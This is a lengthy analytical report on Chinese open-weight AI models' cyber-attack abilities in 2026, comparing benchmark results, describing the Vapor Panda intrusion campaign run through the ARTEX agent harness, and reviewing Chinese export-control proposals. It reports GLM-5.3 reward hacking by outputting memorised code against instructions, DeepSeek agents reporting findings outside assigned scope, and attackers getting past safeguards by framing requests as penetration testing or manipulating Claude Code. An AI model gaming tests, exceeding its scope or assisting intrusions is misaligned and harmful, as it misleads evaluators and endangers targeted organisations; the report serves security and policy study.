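When Z.ai launched the model, six weeks before Anthropic's report, it described several layers of protection, including systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, according to Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen. Z.ai also argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, rather than a few closed-model companies controlling them. Critics replied that the protections become harder to enforce once people can download and alter the model. They are right about screening and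 monitoring, but they don't address Z.ai's point about who gets to use the best defensive tools.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also responded to the launch, warning on 17 August about open-weight models with cyber skills at or near the state of the art, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI has the same commercial interest as Anthropic.

Tom's Hardware argues that the safeguard results in Anthropic's report are unsurprising, because people already share altered versions of open-weight models and often use them for legitimate security testing. It adds that running an altered GLM-5.3 at a useful speed would take an enormous amount of computing power. The first point is fair, but it only makes the finding less novel, not less serious. The computing requirement rules out most individuals, but not a group that can rent a server. Such a group might pay more than the experiment's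 $20.40, because that figure uses the prices of Z.ai's hosted service.

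## Endurance: tests of long attacks in autumn 2026

GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at exploiting known browser flaws, but an exploit is only one part of an attack on a company. Two tests from October and November 2026 gave very different results on how well Chinese models handle the rest. In one, GLM-5.3 finished three of 13 attacks, while two American models finished nearly all of theirs. In the other, a DeepSeek model did almost as well as a cyber model that OpenAI offers only to approved partners.

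### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of general endurance comes from METR, an American nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve for the model's chance of success, much like CAISI's ability formula but with the logarithm of the human time in place of difficulty. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may take much less or much more time.

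AISI estimates that The Last Ones is a 20-hour task. If a model's chance of success halves each time a task lengthens by the model's horizon, a model with a four-hour horizon would complete it about 3% of the time (0.5^5), and one with a 16-hour horizon about 42% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because METR's curve falls more gently for very long tasks.

METR's January 2026 table listed GPT-5's time horizon as about three and a half hours. In May, METR put Mythos Preview's at 16 hours or more and said that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

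METR doesn't appear to have published a time horizon for DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3. Its comparisons of Chinese and American models are much older. It found DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, about as capable of working alone as the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released six months earlier. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that followed, was only slightly better.

A new time-horizon estimate for GLM-5.3 would be useful, but it wouldn't explain why GLM-5.2 stalled on The Last Ones, because a task can take a person eight hours if it has a hundred easy steps or one very hard one. Tests of long attacks partly share this problem, but they at least record where a model stopped.

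### Irregular's 13 scenarios

Irregular, the security firm that found GLM-5.2 weak at sustained execution, measures this ability with a private set of simulated attacks. Its working draft, *CyScenarioBench*, explains how the firm builds them. Researchers study a real incident and identify the decisions the attacker faced. They turn these into an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to the goal and what each step requires, and then build a new network around it.

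The model has to choose a route, keep track of which passwords open which machines, and recover when something fails. Some networks have monitoring tools that react to what the attacker does, and some have simulated employees the model can try to deceive. This makes the scenarios more realistic than The Last Ones, where nothing reacts to a noisy attacker. Irregular accepts that the scenarios still can't reproduce the complexity of a real organisation, and they don't yet fully test several models working together.

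GLM-5.2 completed none of these scenarios. In August, Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model to complete one, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. In October, Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13 at least once. Pogorelec describes how the model moved from an application to internal services, found other ways through the network when needed, and coordinated its work across several machines. It also repaired its own scripts when they failed, which suggests it can recover from at least some of its mistakes.

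The leading American models did far better. The Straits Times reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, completed nine of ten scenarios, and Realtid reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed all 12 of its scenarios. The two models were evaluated separately, on tests that were not identical.

The different numbers of scenarios make the size of the gap uncertain, but they probably don't account for the whole gap. If GPT-6 Astra's ten scenarios were all among GLM-5.3's 13, GLM-5.3 completed at most three of those ten. If the two sets had no scenarios in common but were equally hard, two equally capable models would produce a gap this large or larger in GPT-6 Astra's favour only about once in 460 comparisons. GLM-5.3 could still have faced a harder set or had fewer attempts at each scenario.

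Irregular's results also suggest a longer lag than CAISI's four months. The firm had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, seven months before Kimi K3 came out. Seven months is only a rough estimate, because GPT-5.2 may have completed more scenarios than Kimi K3, in which case the lag would be longer.

### What "at least once" hides

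As with CAISI's count of browser flaws, a scenario counts as completed after one success, so more attempts can raise the total even if the model doesn't change. The published accounts of the GLM-5.3 test don't say how many attempts it had. If it had ten at each scenario, or 130 in all, it could have completed its three scenarios with anywhere from three to 30 successful attempts, a success rate between 2% and 23%.

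A test from November shows the same effect with real figures. The Israeli security firm A Security built web applications with planted vulnerabilities and ran each model three times. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash both found 86% of the vulnerabilities per run. Over three runs, GLM-5.3 found every vulnerability at least once, so its misses must have varied between runs. Gemini found only 93% and missed the other 7% every time.

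Counting successes this way can therefore make the more erratic of two models with the same success rate look better. The method is reasonable for estimating what a patient attacker could eventually do, but less useful for judging a single attempt.

### Remembered code and claims of discovery

In a test where researchers had added vulnerabilities to open-source programs, Irregular found that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful flaw-finding runs it examined. An AI agent helped review GLM-5.3's transcripts.

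Pogorelec explains that the remembered code gave GLM-5.3 an early clue in some runs, but in others it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached. The 80% figure therefore doesn't show how often the model would have failed without its memory. If a model succeeds in 50 of 100 runs and memory contributes to 40 of those successes, it might succeed in anywhere from ten to 50 runs without memory.

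Planted flaws are especially easy for a model to find from memory, because it may have seen the original program without them. A flaw that was always in the program would also be in the version the model remembers.

The finding makes a high score on planted flaws in public code poor evidence that a model can find new ones, but it doesn't weaken every claim of discovery as much. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a discovery that a remembered fix can't explain. GPT-6 Astra found a previously unknown memory error in a widely used open-source database and built an exploit that could run code on the server. The error was present even in the newest version available at the time.

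A model can reproduce code memorised in training even without internet access. To prevent this, testers can use private code or write new programs. A Security wrote new applications, so GLM-5.3's 86% can't come from memorised copies of them, though its training data may have included many similar mistakes. Irregular has also found memorised code in closed models' answers, so correcting for memorisation wouldn't necessarily widen the gap between Chinese and American models.

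The planted-flaw test did not forbid using memory. In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so, word for word, to reach the correct answer. Irregular calls this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a test while bypassing its purpose. The model may instead be bad at following that instruction, but either way, a tester who checks only the answers would overestimate its ability.

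### The November study of simulated networks

A study reported by Wired in November made the gap look much smaller. Vals, an AI evaluation company, built two simulated company networks. In the first, the model had to break in through a public website. In the second, it had to break into one company's network and use it to reach another's. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* names Nikil Ravi as one of the researchers and Rayan Krishnan as the head of Vals.

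GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only through a restricted programme, performed best. It completed an average of about 81% of the objectives across the two networks, compared with 73% for DeepSeek. On the second network, OpenAI's model completed 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek completed 21, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*.

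The results for the first network can be worked out if the overall figures are plain averages of the two.

| | First network (calculated) | Second network | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol Daybreak | about 75% | 87% | 81% |
| DeepSeek | about 78% | 68% | 73% |

On this calculation, DeepSeek was slightly ahead on the first network and 19 points behind on the second, which involved the longer chain of dependent steps. The eight-point average therefore describes the gap poorly. Mediafax likewise reported that DeepSeek sometimes matched or slightly beat the American model and that the difference was clearer in the more complex scenario.

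Two networks are a small sample, though. DeepSeek missed six more objectives than OpenAI's model on the second network, but a single obstacle could have caused several of those misses if later objectives depended on getting past it. Neither account gives the DeepSeek version, the number of runs or the token budget, so it is hard to say how repeatable the result is.

The difference in cost is much clearer. One attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol, so DeepSeek was at least five times cheaper, and possibly more than 20 times. Krishnan sees this as an advantage for companies that want to test their own defences.

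GPT-6 Sol Daybreak may also not be OpenAI's strongest cyber model. On 5 November OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, which it described as a major advance in security research and offered only to selected customers. Alex Zenla, a co-founder of the security company Edera, warned that American laboratories may have better unreleased systems.

### Whether the two results conflict

Irregular's test and the Vals study appear to disagree about how close Chinese models are, but they counted different things and compared different models.

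| | Irregular | Vals |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese model | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek |
| American models | GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Sol Daybreak |
| Counted as success | a whole scenario, finished at least once | each objective |
| Chinese result | 3 of 13 | 73% |
| American result | 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 | 81% |

Scores depend heavily on whether a test gives credit for partial attacks. In the Vals study, DeepSeek got credit for 21 of 31 objectives on the second network, but a run like that would have scored zero if the test had counted only complete attacks.

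In a chain of 31 steps where the first failure ends the attempt, a model that gets each step right 97% of the time completes about 64% of the steps on average, and one with a 99% success rate per step completes about 85%. These averages are close to the two models' results on the second network. But the less reliable model finishes the whole chain in only 39% of attempts, compared with 73% for the other, so a gap of 21 points in steps completed becomes 34 points in finished attacks. Real networks have several routes and allow retries, so these figures only show the direction of the effect.

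The choice of American model probably matters as much. Irregular compared GLM-5.3 with GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and Vals compared DeepSeek with GPT-6 Sol Daybreak. If GPT-6 Sol is much weaker than GPT-6 Astra on long attacks, DeepSeek could be close to Sol but far behind Astra. Neither test included both GPT-6 models, so the results don't show whether Sol is much weaker.

The models may also have received different amounts of help. According to The Geek, the models in the Vals study carried out multi-stage instructions. If Vals told them what to do at each stage, it did some of the planning that Irregular leaves to the model. Irregular's networks can also include monitoring that responds to an attack, while the accounts of the Vals study mention no defences.

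However, defences alone don't seem to stop the Chinese models. A Security's web applications had firewalls and limits on the rate of requests, yet DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the vulnerabilities in every run, more than any of the five closed models. But A Security gave the models 100 leads, each a fairly short problem, and ran them inside its own system of four cooperating agents, which handled much of the organisation. The closed models also came only from Google, xAI and OpenAI, and the two that Infosecurity Magazine names, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, were not their developers' strongest.

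The results are therefore compatible, since Chinese models do well when the problem is short or when something else organises the work, but fall behind when they have to complete a long attack alone. GLM-5.2 showed the same pattern in the summer. GLM-5.3 completed three scenarios where GLM-5.2 completed none, but the closed models it trails have also improved. A direct check would be to run GLM-5.3, DeepSeek, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the same networks and publish the success rate per attempt.

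### Token budgets and tools

A model's result on a long attack also depends on how long the testers let it work. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on The Last Ones and on a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the computing used, and the institute saw no plateau. For a budget of T tokens, this means roughly

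steps completed = a + b · log₁₀(T),

where a and b depend on the model. Each tenfold increase in tokens adds the same number of steps. In an invented example, a model that completes eight steps with 10 million tokens and 12 with 100 million would complete 16 with a billion.

This could favour cheap models. At the prices AISI used in July, one 100-million-token run of Opus 4.6 cost as much as 71 runs of the same length with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If an attacker spent the same money on one long DeepSeek run and the rule still held, the model in the invented example would gain about seven steps (4 × log₁₀ 71).

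But that run would use 7.1 billion tokens, far more than AISI's usual limit of 100 million, and the rule may no longer hold well before that point. The run would also take about two months at the pace of GPT-6.2 Astra, which used 73.1 million tokens in 15.4 hours in a recent AISI test. A model that lacks a necessary skill may gain nothing from the extra time.

In its study, Vals may have given DeepSeek a generous token budget even though the cost was only $2 to $3. At the July price for DeepSeek V4 Pro of $1.19 per 100 million tokens, that would buy about 170 to 250 million tokens. This is a guess, because Vals may have used another version and paid different prices.

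Combining models can help too. Lebovic (2026), in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, on ten intrusion problems with budgets of 5 million and 25 million tokens. DeepSeek was the weaker model, but it approached the problems differently. The pair could therefore do more than either model alone, a gain that tests of single models don't measure.

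Better tools might make an even bigger difference. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes a test of 18 models by the American consulting firm Booz Allen. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with a score of 13. Booz Allen then connected it to an attack harness, software that links a model to hacking tools and keeps it on task. With the harness, Sonnet 5 rivalled Mythos, which had scored 80.

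A harness can provide some of what GLM-5.2 lacked by recording progress and bringing the model back to the plan. If it helped a Chinese model as much as it helped Sonnet 5, Irregular's results would seriously understate what a well-equipped attacker could do. Booz Allen says its results strongly suggest that fully capable combinations already exist. But it hasn't tested Chinese or other open-weight models with optimised harnesses, so the size of the effect for GLM-5.3 is unknown.

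### A harder network

On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much better security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route to the goal. AISI told the model to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the company's research department, but not how to do it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that weren't interrupted. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

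Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the cost of a typical run:

| | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These runs required endurance, since the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired tools over many hours. The models also had some advantages. AISI had switched off their safeguards, and a network configuration mistake let them reach internal systems that they should have had to break into. The network was small and had no cloud services, and although its machines had automatic protection, nobody was watching for an attack. A real company could be harder to attack in some of these respects, though many have weaker controls.

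AISI reported no result for an open-weight model. The existing ones would probably fail. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in The Last Ones, which GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completes, and even GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy. GLM-5.3 is the most likely exception because it has improved so much since GLM-5.2, but it completed only three of 13 scenarios, so there is little reason to expect it to break a network that took GPT-6 Astra almost two days.

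## Chinese open-weight models in use by attackers and defenders

Irregular's scenarios test what a model can do alone, but real attackers can choose targets, supply stolen data and step in when a model gets stuck. In October 2026 the American security firm CrowdStrike described a group that worked this way with a DeepSeek model and attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days.

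### What the DeepSeek agents did

The group CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda targeted organisations including foreign ministries, telecom providers, and American defence and semiconductor companies. It used ARTEX, an open-source harness that can work with almost any language model. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, ARTEX gives the model a command line, a shared record of discoveries, and a planner that divides an intrusion into tasks for several agents. Vapor Panda ran it mostly on DeepSeek, with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify.

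Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes how the group divided the work. A person picked the targets, set the goals and gave further instructions in Chinese at decision points. The agents chose and ran the commands, and tried another route when one failed. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike recovered transcripts in which the operator told the agents to extract administrators' passwords and look for computers without CrowdStrike's detection software.

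In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a 2022 export from the body's mail server. The export contained authentication keys that had probably not changed since. The agent used them to read mailboxes and, in one user's sent mail, found settings for remote access to the internal network. It combined these settings with another key, which the operator said came from a 2024 leak. The agent did much of the work, but it started with stolen files from the operator.

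Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυνβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ* connects this case with a breach of the Greek foreign ministry. The connection is the newspaper's inference, since CrowdStrike doesn't name the Greek body, and the head of Greece's cybersecurity authority has blamed the breach on a known Chinese group without publicly naming the group.

Chinese models perform weakly on long attacks in the laboratory. Vapor Panda's results are compatible with this, because ARTEX and the operator can both compensate for a model's difficulty sustaining a long attack.

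The main gain was speed. Adam Meyers, who runs CrowdStrike's counter-adversary operations, said that a person typing commands issues up to 40 an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. ARTEX does a lot by trial and error, so its progress doesn't rise in proportion to the number of commands.

In a single intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, 14 times the total limit for a run on AISI's range. This would cost about $17 at the $1.19 per 100 million tokens that AISI calculated for DeepSeek V4 Pro in July, and about $1,190 with Opus 4.6. These figures are rough because Vapor Panda may have used another DeepSeek version and paid different prices. It may also have saved money by running the model on its own hardware, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*.

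### Nine organisations or 140

CrowdStrike's report confirms that the attackers were active inside nine organisations, where they installed a backdoor, a program that lets them return later. The company told CyberScoop that the group had compromised about 140 organisations, but that figure includes targets where CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the intrusion succeeded.

The group therefore got into between 5% and 70% of its targets. Even an exact figure wouldn't measure DeepSeek's own success rate, because the operator's decisions, the stolen data and the second model affected the result too. It is also unknown how many organisations the group would have breached in those 11 days without AI.

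### How CrowdStrike identified the group

The published attribution rests mainly on infrastructure. The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike linked the server controlling ARTEX to infrastructure it associates with Vapor Panda. CrowdStrike has tracked the group since 2021 and analysed its servers, malware and targets, so it could compare the new attacks with earlier ones.

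The operator's use of Chinese and choice of ARTEX, which anyone can download, are weaker evidence. CrowdStrike concluded that an individual based in China, not a confirmed state-linked group, probably carried out separate ARTEX attacks on South Korean financial institutions. CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda a "China-nexus" group, meaning it sees a link to China, but the term alone doesn't establish that the Chinese government ordered the attacks.

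Outsiders can't fully check the attribution because much of the evidence is CrowdStrike's own. CrowdStrike also sells the kind of detection software it recommends against such attacks. That is a reason to be cautious about how it describes the threat, though it gives the company no obvious motive to name the wrong group or model.

### Why attackers choose DeepSeek

Vapor Panda's choice of model was typical. In an alert on 13 November, the FBI said that Chinese models were the most common on attacker-controlled ARTEX systems, and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) quotes the bureau's reasons: a balance of capabilities, low cost, and a lack of visible safeguards when the user presents the work as penetration testing (an authorised attack meant to find security flaws). CAISI had found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2's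 refusals.

The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 also found that Chinese hackers preferred DeepSeek for its low cost and weak safeguards. According to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, TeamT5 had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3 and believed that the stronger model was too expensive for hackers to run. The capability of the best open-weight model is therefore a poor guide to what most attackers are using.

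TeamT5 says Chinese state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI to do routine tasks and develop malware. The timing suggests that AI helped, but the groups could also have grown or received new orders.

Attackers don't always succeed with these tools. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) describes a case that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, uncovered in the summer. The hacker sent instructions over Telegram to an agent that ran mainly on DeepSeek. The agent searched for exposed servers, downloaded public exploit code and tried it without further help. In one session it identified 84 servers. Only one looked vulnerable, and the attack on it failed because the server lacked a setting the exploit needed.

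None of the agent's autonomous attacks succeeded. The hacker also attacked more than 460 systems by hand and got into three. This doesn't show that the hacker was better than the agent, because at a success rate of three in 460, even 84 separate attacks would all fail more than half the time. Unit 42 was impressed by the agent's selection of targets, which it said took minutes instead of hundreds of hours.

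Rohit Nambiar, a researcher in Google's threat intelligence group, said he had no evidence of fully autonomous hacking in the ARTEX attacks Google had studied. Unit 42's case came close to full autonomy in its method but not in its results.

### Closed models in attackers' hands

Keeping a model's weights private doesn't prevent this kind of misuse. In November 2025, almost a year before CrowdStrike's report, Anthropic announced that a group it considered Chinese and state-sponsored had used Claude to spy on about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025) reports that the attackers manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into doing 80 to 90% of the work autonomously.

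Anthropic was able to detect and disrupt the campaign in mid-September 2025 because the attackers were using its service. DeepSeek could do the same to customers of its own service, but not to someone running a downloaded copy. Unit 42 found the hacker only because his agent had set up a file server incorrectly and exposed the whole operation.

This advantage has limits. Anthropic can report only the campaigns it notices, and nobody knows how many it misses. Attackers can also use other people's accounts. Amazon observed ARTEX agents stealing credentials for AI models and using them to pay for the search for more. The theft may go unnoticed until the account's owner receives the bill.

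Some groups combine Chinese and American products. The security company Deepwatch describes a campaign against targets in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan that used DeepSeek V4 Pro for reasoning and Claude Code to run commands. Claude Code normally uses Claude, but people can connect it to other companies' models, so finding it in an attack doesn't prove that the attackers used Claude. The security firm CyCraft found a clearer case of someone using an American model, in which a company selling hacking software asked ChatGPT about decrypting a stolen Signal database.

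### Defenders who chose Chinese models

Weak safeguards can also help defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models for other developers, used GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach of its systems in July 2026 after American models declined to help. An investigator has to show a model the attacker's commands and code and ask what they do. A filter for dangerous content may block those questions as readily as the attacker's.

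American developers offer less restricted models to vetted customers, but a company in the middle of an incident may not have time to apply. An open-weight model is available immediately to anyone who can rent the hardware, and the company can keep the evidence on machines it controls. The Hugging Face case shows only that GLM-5.2 would carry out such an investigation, not that it is better at it than the American models.

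The other prominent example is a contest on HackerOne, a platform where organisations invite outsiders to report flaws in their systems. Metz describes in *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI* how the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's open-weight models to win the three-month contest in the summer of 2026. The targets belonged to government agencies, banks, hotels and airlines.

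The contest used live systems with real flaws, which makes it more realistic than a test with planted ones. But it is a weak comparison of models, because Tenzai's staff, its software and the hours it spent also contributed to the win. For a fair comparison, Tenzai would have to repeat the contest with a closed model and the same budget, but the best flaws would already be gone by then.

### Comparisons in finding flaws

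Several firms and researchers have run more controlled comparisons. Semgrep, which sells software that checks code for flaws, tested GLM-5.2 on a type of flaw in which a web application shows users other people's records without checking whether they have permission to see them. GLM-5.2 scored about 39%, and Claude Code scored 32 to 37%.

These percentages are F1 scores, which combine two measures. Recall R is the share of real flaws that the model finds, and precision P is the share of its reports that are correct:

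F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A model that finds 60% of the flaws but is right in only 29% of its reports has an F1 score of about 39%, and so does one that finds 30% of the flaws and is right in 56% of its reports. The first would suit an attacker who can test every report automatically, and the second would suit a small company that has to check them by hand. The F1 score alone doesn't show which of the two GLM-5.2 resembles.

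Semgrep's figures compare GLM-5.2 with Claude Code, although Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, presents the result as GLM-5.2 matching Mythos. Z.ai's broader claims of parity with Mythos had no independent confirmation at the time. A lead of two to seven points on a single type of flaw supports only the narrower conclusion that GLM-5.2 was competitive with a leading American coding tool at one common task.

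Noah Lebovic's April 2026 test of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1 had only ten problems, so one lucky success would change a model's score by ten percentage points. The gain he found from combining the two models is still useful for anyone searching for flaws. If two models each find half of the flaws in a program and their successes are unrelated, together they find 75%.

The most favourable result for the Chinese models comes from A Security's November 2026 test of web applications. Infosecurity Magazine gives the cost per validated finding for four of the seven models tested.

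| Model | Planted flaws found per run | Cost per finding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93% | $0.81 |
| GLM-5.3 | 86% | $10.49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86% | $9.54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | at most 86% | $31.85 |

Each test environment contained 14 flaws. DeepSeek's score of 93% corresponds to 13 flaws and Gemini's 86% to 12, a difference of one flaw per environment. With three runs per model, that difference is too small to establish that DeepSeek is better, but the scores suggest that the two are close.

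The difference in cost is much larger, but the figures cover only the four agents that tested the leads. They exclude the cost of discovering the leads, using a browser, writing reports and coordinating the work. If those items added $5 per finding for every model, DeepSeek would cost $5.81 per finding and Gemini $14.54, and DeepSeek's advantage would fall from a factor of 12 to 2.5. A Security also calculated GLM-5.3's costs from official prices and the other models' costs from what it paid.

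GLM-5.3 was slightly more expensive than Gemini, so Chinese models aren't always cheaper. DeepSeek reported findings outside the assigned lead in at least 4.5% of cases, compared with less than 2.5% for every other model. An attacker may welcome the extra findings, but a company testing its own defences could end up testing other systems without permission.

Semgrep, Tenzai and A Security sell security products or services, not language models. They have no obvious reason to favour Chinese models over American ones, but a firm benefits from showing that its own system can get excellent results from a cheap model.

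### Why finding flaws is easier to match

Z.ai reported that its GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but completed only about half as many exploitation tasks. One reason is that a model looking for flaws can examine the same code several times and needs to succeed only once, while an exploit for a hardened program consists of many steps that must all work together.

Suppose one model gets a step right 90% of the time and another 97%. If finding a flaw takes one such step and each model has three tries, both find it more than 99.8% of the time, and no realistic test could tell them apart. If an exploit takes ten steps, the first model completes it in 35% of attempts and the second in 74%. With three full attempts, the figures rise to 72% and 98%, so the gap narrows but remains large.

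Finding a flaw and exploiting it also require different knowledge. Many flaws resemble earlier ones, so a model trained on a great deal of code can recognise them. An exploit depends on the exact layout and defences of one target, so the model has to experiment and adapt.

The amount of extra work needed to exploit a flaw after finding it depends on the target. Exploiting the web flaw that Semgrep tested requires little more than requesting another user's record. In a browser engine, triggering the flaw is only the second of ExploitBench's five levels. Chinese and American models can therefore perform equally well in a test on web applications but show a wide gap in a test on browsers, and both results can be correct.

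The attackers of autumn 2026 mostly needed the easier hacking skills. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, said ARTEX's users still relied on stolen credentials and unpatched systems. DeepSeek's weakness at writing browser exploits made no difference in attacking a mail server whose keys had probably not changed in four years.

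## Chinese limits on releasing cyber-capable models

The attackers of autumn 2026 could run DeepSeek's models privately because the company publishes the models' weights. On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed export rules that would cover some AI hacking tools and the core technology of the country's most advanced models. By mid-November, Alibaba had released a flagship model without publishing its weights, and Tencent and Moonshot AI had reportedly made their new models worse at cyberattacks.

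### What the draft would ban

The proposal would add 40 technologies to the catalogue China uses to control exports of know-how, 23 of them in AI. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six AI technologies that companies could not export and 17 that would need a licence (*技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, 2026).

*New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the law firm Akin, lists the two entries that deal directly with hacking. The draft would ban the export of AI technology that generates malicious code and keeps changing it to avoid detection, if the technology meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI-assisted vulnerability discovery above certain benchmarks would need an export licence. The milder treatment makes sense because defenders also need to find flaws.

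Exploit development, where GLM-5.3 improved so much, falls between the two because defenders also write exploits. In its published answers to questions, the ministry doesn't say whether the ban would cover a general-purpose model that can write exploits. Jincheng Tongda & Neal think a system's intended use may matter as well as its ability, which would favour a general coding model over a purpose-built attack tool.

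The ministry says it wants to keep such technology from non-state actors and other malicious groups (statement reprinted in IT之家, *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*, 2026). An export rule addresses only part of that risk because it doesn't stop people in China from using the same tools. Charles Li of TeamT5 also sees a strategic motive. In Ding and Anderson's November Bloomberg report on the new releases, he says Beijing increasingly treats these capabilities as strategic assets.

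### The test for a "world-leading" model

Companies would also need a licence to export the core technology of the most advanced models, including their weights, source code and architecture. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model qualifies if it meets any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10^26 computing operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
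- It ranks in the global top ten.

No released Chinese model was thought to have met the first condition, 10^26 training operations, by 20 October. The largest training runs used about a fifth of that amount. A mixture-of-experts model can be very large and still fall far below the threshold, because training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations. Alibaba trained an earlier flagship on 36 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date*.

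Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, meet the second condition, but GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro do not. A rule based on size alone would therefore miss both the strongest open-weight cyber model and the DeepSeek models that attackers prefer. ChinaTalk expects the next models from DeepSeek and Z.ai to pass 2 trillion parameters, but a developer could deliberately stay just below the limit.

The top-ten condition could apply to the smaller models. It covers overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency, so a mediocre model could qualify on usage alone. The draft names no official ranking. Akin notes that the condition depends on a model's ranking at the time of export, so a model could need a licence one month and not the next if newer models pushed it down the list.

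Accounts of the draft differ on which models the size and ranking conditions cover. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes them as applying to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for data that could harm national security or public safety if leaked. The two law firms treat models trained on such data as a separate entry, so on their reading a very large model would need a licence whatever data its developer used.

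### Whether publishing weights is an export

The ministry's basic test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to somewhere outside it. Its answers, together with the law firms' explanations, give these results for a restricted model:

| What the company does | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app or website | not an export of the model |
| Installs a lightweight version on users' devices | not an export of the model |
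| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | export, automatic licence possible |
| Gives the weights to a foreign customer | export, licence needed |
| Publishes the weights for anyone | export, automatic licence possible |
| Shares technology that is already public | outside the controls |

Publishing weights would therefore count as an export, but the ministry says companies could generally go ahead as soon as they report it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) describes an ordinary procedure with two stages, of up to 30 and 15 working days. Together they could take up to nine weeks, a long delay for a model only four months behind its American rivals.

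Automatic licences would apply only to restricted technologies, not to banned ones. If the ministry decided that a model's hacking ability fell under the ban, the developer couldn't use an automatic licence to publish it. The details remain unsettled, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to treat the promised exceptions as already in force.

### Where the draft stands

The comment period ended on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still called the proposal a consultation draft in an article dated 3 December, and no final rules seem to have been announced by then.

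For the previous revision of the catalogue, the ministry asked for comments on 2 January 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. The changes took effect on 15 July, the date of MOFCOM's *关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2025). If the AI rules take about as long, they would take effect around late April 2027.

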